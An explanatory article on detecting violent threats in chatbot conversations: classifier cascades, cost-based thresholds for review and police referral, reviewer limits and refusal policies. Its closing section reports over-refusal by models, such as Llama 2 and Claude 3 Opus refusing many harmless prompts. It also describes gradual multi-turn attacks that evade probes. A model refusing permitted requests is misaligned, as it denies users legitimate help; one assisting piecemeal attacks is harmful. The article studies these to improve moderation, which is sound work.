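A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only when the first is inconclusive. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the cheap check is a probe with two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and treats it as harmful if the score reaches the upper one. Gemini classifies the requests in between. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Gemini had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, and a cascade at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost still did better than Gemini alone. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

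For threats, the last check should be a person. Suppose that a service handles 1 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a stated intent to harm someone:

1. A cheap classifier scores every conversation. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20,000.
2. A reasoning model applies the written policy to those 20,000 or so conversations. It flags 85 of the 95 harmful ones and 400 harmless ones.
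3. Reviewers read the remaining 485 conversations, about 18% of which are harmful, and decide what to do.

Fewer than 1 in 200 of the classifier's flags are correct. That would be unworkable if they all went to reviewers, but it is acceptable here because the reasoning model reads only 2% of the traffic and discards most of the mistakes. The classifier mainly needs high recall, since nobody will look again at the 5 harmful conversations it missed. OpenAI does the same for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine.

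The company has to test each check on the conversations that reach it. The 20,000 harmless conversations in the example are the ones that looked most like threats, so the reasoning model will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. The best cut-off for each check also depends on the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does.

A slow check can run in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way and intervenes later if it finds something unsafe. This is reasonable for finding users whom staff should review, but it is too late if the chatbot has already sent someone instructions for a weapon.

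### Scoring messages and conversations

Suppose a user complains about a former colleague, asks the next day when her office opens, and later asks how visitors get past reception. A detector that scores each message separately might give them 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, well below a threshold of 0.5. It can't use the fact that the later messages are about the former colleague's office. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would flag all three messages, but it would also flag other users' ordinary questions about opening hours.

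Mishra and colleagues define this kind of risk formally. A conversation qualifies if it breaks the policy as a whole, every message scores below the message threshold, and a detector that takes earlier messages into account would score the conversation above a conversation threshold. Kaushik and colleagues found this problem on Roblox, where the filter caught isolated explicit words but missed grooming and other harm that developed over a conversation.

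Scoring messages separately also produces more false positives in long conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 200 user messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag. Heavy users would come under suspicion mainly because they send more messages.

The simplest remedy is to give a guard model the whole conversation each time the user adds a message, but this requires more computation as the conversation grows. Mishra and colleagues instead keep a running record of three signals: how far the subject has drifted from the start, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A weighted sum of the signals worked poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60 on synthetic conversations. A small neural network trained on synthetic conversations reached an AUROC of 0.919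 on conversations written by people.

Tests that score a detector on whole conversations should also record how many messages passed before it flagged the risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a system for detecting risk in mental health chats had lower recall for single turns than for whole conversations, largely because the system and the human annotators disagreed about when the risk first appeared. A detector that recognises a plan only in the final message might leave no time to respond.

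It also helps to give each conversation separate labels for intent and content, as *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes. A user who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread, for example, may get harmful content without having harmful intent.

Some patterns appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of cases involving harm to others, changes that included these summaries improved the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 52%. Better handling of context within one long conversation improved it by 16%. The tests used deliberately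 difficult cases and measured ChatGPT's replies, so they do not show how many additional dangerous users the detector would flag. Carrying notes from one chat to the next also intrudes further on privacy, which is a good reason to keep them few and short-lived.

### Training data for rare events

At the rate in the cascade example, staff would have to read 10 million random conversations to find 1,000 with a stated intent to harm. Engineers therefore use synthetic examples, usually written by a language model, to fill out the training data.

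A detector trained on synthetic data can learn to rely on features unrelated to harm. In CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program can classify them perfectly by counting turns. Mishra and colleagues built their own collection from pairs of conversations with the same topic and length, one harmful and one harmless. But some of the harmless conversations mentioned historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the signal for accumulated personal information could rate these conversations as riskier than the harmful ones.

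Harmless examples that look harmful, known as hard negatives, are at least as important as synthetic threats, because ordinary harmless traffic is too easy to classify. When Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of everyday harmless requests as attacks, but 14% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. Hard negatives for a threat detector need to include crime fiction, news reports, song lyrics, gaming talk and messages from people who have received threats.

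Hard negatives are most useful when they differ from a harmful example in only one respect. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) pairs each dangerous dialogue with a safe one that keeps the same structure but changes the parts that reveal the user's intent. For example, engineers could pair "If she gets custody, I'll kill her" with a conversation where a character in a script says the same line. The detector then can't tell the two apart by learning to flag custody disputes.

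Training on more varied data does not remove every weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations that gradually turned malicious and on similar ones that did not. In testing, the probe they selected still missed 26% of these gradual attacks, compared with 9% of attacks in short prompts.

### A test protocol

Published benchmarks cannot replace a local test, and some do not test detectors. For example, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) measures how 27 models answered single prompts in English.

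The company should set aside real conversations before training begins and divide them by user and date, not by message. Otherwise, near-copies of a message can end up in both the training data and the test. In Zeng and colleagues' study, 37% of the flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. Testing on a different source is also sensible. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another.

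Reviewers then label a sample of flagged conversations to estimate precision and a sample of unflagged ones to estimate recall. Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 1 million conversations and half of the flags are right, so it has found 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find none that are harmful. The true rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% limit of three divided by the sample size. At that rate, the detector would have missed almost 3,000 harmful conversations, and its recall would be only 25%. Reviewers should therefore read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold or that another detector flagged, and weight the results to represent all traffic.

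A small test sample can make a detector's recall look perfect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) checked a label for users' violent thoughts against 10 messages it had flagged and 10 it had not. The label was right about 8 of the flagged messages and missed none among the unflagged ones. The resulting recall of 100% is weak evidence of how many such messages the label would catch in a large collection of chats.

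The company should report results separately for fiction, news, dialects and languages, and test both harmful and harmless examples in each group. A detector could avoid every false positive in fiction by ignoring anything that resembles a story, but users would soon discover that adding "for my novel" let them avoid detection. Reviewers need to be fluent in the dialect or language they are reviewing, because a familiar joke can look like a threat when read literally. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) tested a classifier on a harmless subject, sorting chats into work, coursework and personal use, and reported its accuracy by country. It was right 84% of the time in Nigeria and 94% in India. With about 50 chats from each country, that gap could be chance. The researchers also read the Urdu and Portuguese chats in English translation. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI published scores in 14 languages,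 including 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba for the larger model at its highest reasoning setting. Those scores are for general exam questions and do not directly measure classification, but they are a good reason to test how well the model classifies content in Yoruba.

The next check is calibration, or whether conversations with a score of 10% really are harmful one time in ten. Reviewers can label a sample from each band of scores and compare the share that is harmful with the average score. A detector may rank conversations well and still fail this check, especially if half of its training examples were harmful. The correction multiplies the odds implied by the score by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

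corrected odds = score odds × (real odds ÷ training odds)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half of the training examples were harmful but only 1 in 1,000 real conversations is harmful, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/999), or about 0.009. The corrected probability is about 0.9% rather than 90%. This correction assumes that the examples are otherwise like real traffic. Synthetic examples rarely are, so the company still has to check the result against labelled conversations.

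The company needs to repeat all these tests after each update to the detector, the policy or the chatbot. Probes need particular care because a new version of the chatbot has different activations for the same text. Retraining a probe on the same data can also change the results. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and found that the error rates could vary substantially. Before switching, the company can run the old and new detectors on the same live traffic and have reviewers read a sample of the conversations that only one flags. It should keep a fixed test set to check whether old errors have returned, and also test on recent conversations to catch new slang and methods of evasion.

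## Setting thresholds from costs and base rates

With a calibrated score, a company knows how likely it is that a conversation is harmful, but it still has to decide what probability justifies acting. A 1% chance that a user is planning a shooting seems ample reason for a staff member to read the chat, but weak grounds for sending armed police to the user's door. Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold for each action, based on how bad a false alarm would be and how bad a missed threat would be.

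### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a user poses a real danger, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless user, C_FN the cost of a missed attack, and q the chance that acting prevents the attack. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is the probability of danger times the cost of an attack. If it acts, it pays C_FP whenever the user is harmless, and a dangerous user still carries out the attack with probability 1 − q:

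cost of doing nothing = p × C_FN

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP + p × (1 − q) × C_FN

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × q × C_FN. Solving for p gives the rule:

act when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + q × C_FN)

Suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. If acting always prevents the attack, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. If acting works one time in ten, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If it works one time in a hundred, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An intervention that seldom works needs stronger evidence because it does the same harm to innocent people for less benefit.

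Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this rule for classifiers. He pointed out that it can be right to act as if something is true even when it is probably false, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting q × C_FN for B and C_FP for H gives the formula above.

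Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the company needs only the ratios between the costs, not their dollar values. But it has to measure them all from the same baseline. Elkan found that the costs supplied with a well-known German credit dataset didn't do this, because they treated a lost profit as a loss of money already held. A company would make a similar mistake if it counted an attack as a loss when it did nothing and counted preventing the same attack as a gain when it stepped in. The threshold rule also requires p to be a real probability, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks cases is not enough.

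### A threshold for each action

C_FP and q both depend on which action the company takes, so no single threshold suits every action. The values below are invented, on a scale where a missed attack counts as 1,000,000.

| Action | Cost if the user is harmless | Chance of preventing an attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the conversation | 1 | 5% | 0.002% |
| Ban the account | 20 | 1% | 0.2% |
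| Refer the user to the police | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |

The 5% for reading a conversation is the chance that it leads to a referral that works, since reading alone prevents nothing. The figure for a ban is low because a banned user can easily carry on elsewhere. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the shooting.

If the company used the 1% threshold for everything, its staff would never open a conversation with a 1-in-200 chance of being a real plan. If it used the review threshold for everything, it would report people to the police when they had a 1-in-50,000 chance of being dangerous.

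The value of q depends on what the company would otherwise do. If it would ban the account anyway, q for a referral is the extra chance of prevention that the police add. The harm from a miss also varies. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, so larger payments warrant more suspicion. Similarly, a plan to attack a full school would justify a lower threshold than a plan to attack one person, if the police were equally likely to stop either.

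### Bayes' rule and rare plans

Real plans for violence are so rare that even a very good detector will produce few scores above 1%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged conversation is a real plan:

probability = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

An illustrative service has 10 million conversations, 10 of which contain real plans. Reviewers read everything its detector flags, and investigators examine what the reviewers pass on. Each of the three stages has 90% recall, and the false positive rates are 0.1% for the detector, 1% for the reviewers and 10% for the investigators.

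| After this stage | Real plans left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Detector | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Review | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Investigation | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a conversation is real by the ratio of the check's recall to its false positive rate. This ratio is 900 for the detector, 90 for the reviewers and 9 for the investigators. The odds start at one in a million, so they are still below one in a thousand after the detector's check.

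Improving recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 10 plans would raise the share of its flags that are real plans from 0.09% to 0.1%, whereas cutting its false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to nearly 0.9%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins.

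A false positive rate of 0.1% is also a demanding assumption. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared guard models with each one's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, and the best caught 78.6% of harmful ones. A 5% rate would produce 500,000 false flags on 10 million harmless conversations, though ordinary traffic is probably much easier to classify than that test. The comparison shows why a company should choose a detector by its recall at the false positive rate it can accept. A DeepSeek model scored 88.5% on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, against the winner's 88.8%, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. Precision on a test set that is half harmful is even less informative, as *SITO* (2026) warns.

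The base rate in the example is also a guess. If there were 1 real plan instead of 10 among the 10 million conversations, only about 7% of the cases left after investigation would be real.

The security expert Bruce Schneier used this kind of arithmetic to argue against searching phone records and other data for terrorists. He wrote in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that nobody can reduce both kinds of error without a well-defined profile of a plot, and that terrorism lacks one. He estimated that such a system would raise tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Chats are better evidence than phone records because a user may state a plan outright. Schneier's argument is still a good one against acting on the detector alone, which in the example would mean about 1,100 wrong referrals for every right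 one.

### When to investigate further

The investigation in the example spares 90 harmless users a referral but misses about 0.8 of a real plan. It is worthwhile only if referring a real plan does less than about 111 times as much good as a wrong referral does harm. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong referral and q is 0.1, that ratio is 100, so the investigation is just worthwhile. If the police always succeeded, the ratio would be 1,000, and the company would do better to refer all 108 people straight after review.

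Doctors face this choice when they can order another test before treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for it. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor rules the disease out without a test. If it is above the upper one, the doctor treats at once, because the disease would still be likely enough to treat after a negative result. Between the two, the doctor tests. With the example's figures and q at 0.1, the company would drop cases below about 0.1%, investigate those between 0.1% and 8%, and refer anything higher immediately. This calculation leaves out the cost of the investigation and the risk that the user acts during it, both of which narrow the range in which the company would investigate.

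### When checks make the same mistakes

The table multiplies the error rates together, which is too optimistic because the only harmless conversations that reach the later checks are those the earlier checks wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flags a dark story or a joke, a person may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose that reviewers forward 20% of the 10,000 false flags to investigators, who wrongly refer 30% of those. The company then refers 600 harmless people instead of 10, and only about 1.2% of its referrals are correct.

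Dependence also has a benefit, since an obvious plan will probably be flagged at every stage. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formulas for cases that must test positive twice. The combined recall is the product of the two recalls plus a covariance, which measures how far the results move together. The combined false positive rate is the product of the two false positive rates plus a separate covariance. For rare events, the covariance in false positives can have a much larger effect. The detector finds 9 plans, so perfect agreement at the later stages could keep at most 1.7 more than the table shows. But the product of the first two false positive rates is only 0.00001, so a covariance of 0.00019 raises the number of harmless conversations still flagged after review from 100 to 2,000.

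Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. Asking several models to vote may therefore add little accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

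This affects cascades in particular, because the expensive model sees only the cases where the cheap one is unsure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that the mistakes that the cheap and expensive graders shared were most common where the cheap one was most confident. Sending those cases to the expensive grader would rarely have corrected them. The problem isn't universal, since the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built outperformed both of its parts. A probe that reads a model's activations may also make different mistakes from a model that reads the text.

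### Ranking instead of cutting off

The best evidence on moderation at a realistic base rate comes from hate speech on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, before the company was sold. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where English dominates, and three trained native speakers labeled each tweet. On average across the languages, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

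The researchers then tested whether software could have done better. For each language they used the most accurate of several public classifiers, which was always Google's Perspective API, and they asked GPT-5.1 for a yes-or-no verdict on each tweet. No cut-off on the classifier scores gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but only by also flagging many that weren't hateful. Many errors were tweets that were merely rude, and others were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. On average, 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores were offensive but permitted.

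The same scores were much more useful for choosing which tweets people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. That group would contain roughly 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one, which is far too many for automatic removal but reasonable for a reviewer.

To estimate how many moderators this would take, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue that ranked tweets by the classifier's score and by the likes, replies and shares each tweet received in its first ten minutes. The simulation assumed that three moderators read each tweet and that each moderator read 100 tweets an hour. Given the number of moderators Twitter had reported and the share of their work that concerned hate, the queue would have prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would have required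 21,665 moderators and cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue. With one moderator reading each tweet instead of three, it would have required 7,222 moderators and cost 2.6% of revenue.

These figures are probably too optimistic for chats. On Twitter, 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the early engagement, so moderators could prevent most of the exposure without finding most of the hate. Private chats have no audience, so moderators can't prioritize them by engagement. A closer comparison is finding 80% of all hateful tweets, regardless of who saw them, which would have cost 16.6% of revenue. Hateful tweets were also about 2,900 times as common as the real plans in the example above, and the simulation assumed that moderators correctly handle every hateful tweet they read.

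On the other hand, a current reasoning model that can read a whole conversation should rank cases better than a classifier that scores one tweet without context. The general finding that a detector can be too weak to make decisions but good enough to order a queue probably carries over.

### Limits on reviewers' time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic constraint on human review. If V is the number of cases in a period, L the time that a proper review of one case takes, and C the reviewer time available, then proper review is possible only if:

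V × L ≤ C

If the 10 million conversations in the example are one day's traffic and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,000 flags takes about 830 hours. At six hours of reading per person, that requires about 140 reviewers a day. A company with 40 reviewers could either spend less than a minute and a half on each flag or spend the full five minutes on fewer than 3,000 of them.

Rushing moderators is a poor solution. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners given less time per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. A hurried moderator might similarly pick whichever decision closes a case fastest.

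Reading only the highest scores is better, provided that the scores still separate real plans from false alarms among the flagged conversations. If they don't, reading 2,900 of the 10,000 would miss more than 6 of the 9 plans. When reviewers read only the highest scores, the cut-off depends on staffing rather than on the costs of the errors. The company can still use the cost rule to judge whether it has enough reviewers. If the rule favours reading everything above 0.002% and the reviewers run out of time at 0.02%, the company is leaving unread many conversations that it has judged worth reading.

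However, a fixed-length queue is unsuitable for referrals. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes choosing a fixed number of cases from deciding each case independently. Review can take a fixed number of cases, but referrals should be decided independently, because whether the police hear about one user should not depend on how alarming other users were that day.

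The order of the review queue also matters. On a social network, the harm from a waiting post grows with its views, as *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) explains. In a chat, the harm depends on how soon the user might act, so a conversation that mentions acting tomorrow should be reviewed before one with a higher score but no date.

Even with enough time, people overlook things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which screeners' miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags in the example are correct, so reviewers who catch 90% of harmful cases in a test set where half the cases are harmful may soon catch a smaller share in actual review.

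Mixing known test cases into reviewers' work can help them notice rare threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched screens for a letter that appeared on one screen in ten. When the researchers added screens that contained the letter and then showed the students where it was, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, and it was largest when the added targets resembled the real ones. Test cases about guns may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a planned arson. Reading a chat is also different from scanning a screen for a letter, so a company would have to check that the method works for its own staff.

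### The objection that lives and privacy have no price

Some people will object to the whole calculation because a death and an intrusion on someone's privacy are different kinds of harm that fall on different people, and nobody can say that one death equals 1,000 intrusions. In medicine, the patient who suffers the side effects usually also gets the benefit, but a user who is visited by armed police because of a short story gets nothing in return.

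The usual reply is that any threshold implies a price, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Turning the formula round gives the ratio of costs at which a given threshold would be right:

C_FN ÷ C_FP = (1 − p) ÷ (q × p)

If a company refers users only when the probability of danger reaches 10%, and believes that referral prevents one attack in ten, it is treating a missed attack as 90 times as bad as a wrong referral. If it refers at 1%, the implied ratio is 990 to 1. Referring no one or everyone also implies a ratio. Since the company can't avoid the comparison, it is better to make it openly, so that others can dispute it.

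I can't find a flaw in that reply, but it doesn't show which ratio is right, or that people who set a threshold for other reasons secretly accept the ratio their threshold implies.

The reply does not settle the matter for someone who thinks it is simply wrong to send police to a person who is 99% likely to be harmless. The objector is defending a right, and the ratio is only a by-product of that position.

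People can also weigh harms without assigning a number to each. Clinicians do this routinely, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, which tries to recover their thresholds from these intuitive judgements. A company could ask its staff, and people outside it, how many wrong police visits they would accept to prevent one killing. Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula includes a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease, and doubling this weight doubles the threshold. The company should not rely on its own weight alone, because a missed attack brings lawsuits and headlines, while most wrong referrals are never reported in the news.

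Uncertainty about the numbers is a more practical difficulty. If a missed attack is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a wrong referral, and a referral prevents between 1% and 50% of attacks, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.02% to 50%. The harm that wrong referrals do to users and police is also poorly measured.

### The case for fixed rules

A fixed rule replaces the probability with facts that a reviewer must find in the conversation. Cheon and colleagues propose one for referrals, which always requires a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety. Normally, the harm must also be imminent and the target identifiable. The company may make an exception if the means and preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. The company would publish these conditions and the facts that decide a case, but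 not its detection algorithm. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied has published the facts that decide a referral.

Rules of this kind have a strong advantage where nobody can measure p. A company can check a detector's calibration against reviewers' labels, because the labels concern the text, but it can't check whether users with a 1% score go on to attack one time in a hundred. Attacks are too few, and the company rarely learns what the other users went on to do. A reviewer's estimate of 1% is therefore little more than a guess, and two reviewers could differ by a factor of ten with no way to show that either was wrong. They are more likely to agree on whether the user named a target.

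Users can also anticipate a published rule and contest its application, but a probability is hard to appeal against. Cheon and colleagues worry that looser criteria lead companies to refer people for what they might do rather than for plans their conversations reveal. The expected-cost rule encourages such referrals whenever the assumed cost of an attack is high enough, since at the 1% threshold it would accept 99 wrong referrals for one right one.

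Fixed rules also make predictable mistakes. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge account. A strict requirement of imminence will miss anyone who has a weapon and a target but hasn't mentioned a date, which is the reason for the exception. A user who knows the rule can also leave out the facts that would trigger it.

A company can use the cost formula to set its threshold for review, where mistakes do little harm and labels are plentiful. Fixed conditions are safer for referral, but the formula is still useful for testing them. Suppose that a company stops requiring imminence when a user has both a weapon and a target, makes 60 more referrals in a year as a result, and learns that one of them concerned a real plan. That is 1.7%, above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the change would be worth keeping on the same assumptions. But with only one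 real case, the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher, and the company would need some years of outcomes from the police before it could be confident either way.

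## Choosing whether to answer, limit, refuse or warn

Few conversations reach a reviewer, but a chatbot must reply to every message, usually within seconds and with no person involved. A wrong reply also does much less damage than a wrong referral. A chatbot can therefore leave out a detail or suggest a helpline on evidence too weak to justify calling the police.

### Seven possible replies

The table lists the replies from mildest to most severe. The evidence listed for each is a suggestion, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a complete scale of this kind.

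| Reply | Evidence of intent needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | None | A user asks what ISIS is |
| Answer without operational detail | None, because the detail is dangerous whoever asks | A user asks how car bombs work |
| Refusal with a reason | None if any useful answer would be dangerous; otherwise a stated intent to harm | A user asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS |
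| Redirection to help | Signs of distress, rage at a real person or attraction to a violent group | A user is thinking of joining ISIS |
| Explicit warning | A stated intent to harm, or repeated requests that the chatbot has already refused | A user who wants to hurt a former colleague keeps asking how to get past her office's reception |
| Ending the chat | The user carries on after a warning | The same user rewords the question |
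| Pausing the account | The same pattern in several chats | The user opens new chats to ask again |

A chatbot can combine these replies. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives sample replies for the three ISIS examples (OpenAI, 2025). The model refuses to write the pamphlet but offers to explain how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them. When the user is thinking of joining, the model describes the group's violence and the legal consequences, and suggests talking to someone they trust or to a crisis service. The model should do this without lecturing.

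Once a chatbot ends a chat, it can't calm the user down or suggest anyone else to talk to, and it may be the only one the user has told. The user can also start again with another company's chatbot. Warning the user before ending the chat gives a novelist the chance to explain, though it also gives someone with a real plan a reason to be more careful.

### Refusing a topic or judging what an answer adds

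The simplest policy is to refuse whole topics, such as explosives. Users can predict it and engineers can test it easily, but it also turns away chemistry students and people who have found an old grenade in the attic. Companies softened this policy by training models to refuse only requests that seemed malicious, which made the wording decisive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material at a distance.

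OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5, is to judge the answer rather than the request. Under its policy, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting and targeted ideas count as facilitation, while a broad overview of well-known methods usually doesn't. OpenAI trains the model to answer fully, give a "safe completion" that stays at a general level, or refuse and offer an alternative. When asked about the pyrotechnic circuit, GPT-5 withheld the specifications and pointed the user to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data.

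During training, each answer to a safety-related request earns a reward equal to its helpfulness times its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical example, a detailed bomb recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal and a general explanation both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the explanation 0.6, so training favors the explanation. However, a slightly unsafe answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the explanation's 0.6. How well the method works therefore depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline answers.

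To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the other version on requests that could be either legitimate or harmful, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes biology and cybersecurity, so the results don't measure how well either version handles threats or extremism.

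The expected-cost rule from the previous section supports this approach, because how much an answer adds to someone's ability to do harm is closely related to q, the chance that acting prevents the attack. Suppose a missed attack is a million times as bad as refusing a harmless user. If withholding an answer would stop one attacker in ten, refusing is right even when only 1 in 100,000 people asking is dangerous. If the answer is widely available in libraries and withholding it would stop one attacker in 10,000, refusing is right only when at least about 1 in 100 is dangerous.

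Anthropic takes much the same approach in its constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's rules, but the two companies reach similar positions on violent requests.

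OpenAI's policy and Claude's constitution also both allow a user's stated intent to override the judgement about what an answer adds. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information it would otherwise give. In the constitution's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife unless the user says it is for killing his sister. Claude can then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking.

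Judging each answer separately lets a patient user get a plan by asking for it in pieces, each of which adds little. The test also suits instructions better than propaganda. A recruitment post doesn't teach anyone how to do anything, so the Spec applies a different rule to it. The model must not praise, endorse or aid violent extremist agendas, but it may discuss them factually or critically. For example, it can quote a line of propaganda for a lesson if it labels the quotation and explains the harm, but it can't write the pamphlet itself, even with a note disowning the group's views.

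The 2025 Spec also lets the model translate or summarise restricted material that the user pastes in. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and that other tools could translate it. This reasoning is sensible for someone who has received a threat in a foreign language, but less convincing for an attacker's manifesto, because a full translation counts as extremist content under the definition suggested earlier. A company that uses that definition should include it in its translation rules, or reviewers and the chatbot will apply different policies.

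OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its update of 29 October 2026 added a section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and the document similar overall, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide.

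### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy allows. The best-known early test is *XSTest* by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), who wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use violent words innocently, as in a question about killing a computer process, and others ask about historical events or violence in video games. The researchers added 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so that a model couldn't get a perfect result by answering everything. Llama 2, with the system prompt that Meta first recommended, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 refused about 6%.

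Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* with an automated process. They had one model write harmful requests, rewrote these as harmless requests that sounded similar, and used several other models to remove any that were still harmful. This gave them 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence and hate. About 1,000 of the prompts were especially hard, and Claude 3 Opus refused roughly nine in ten of those. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

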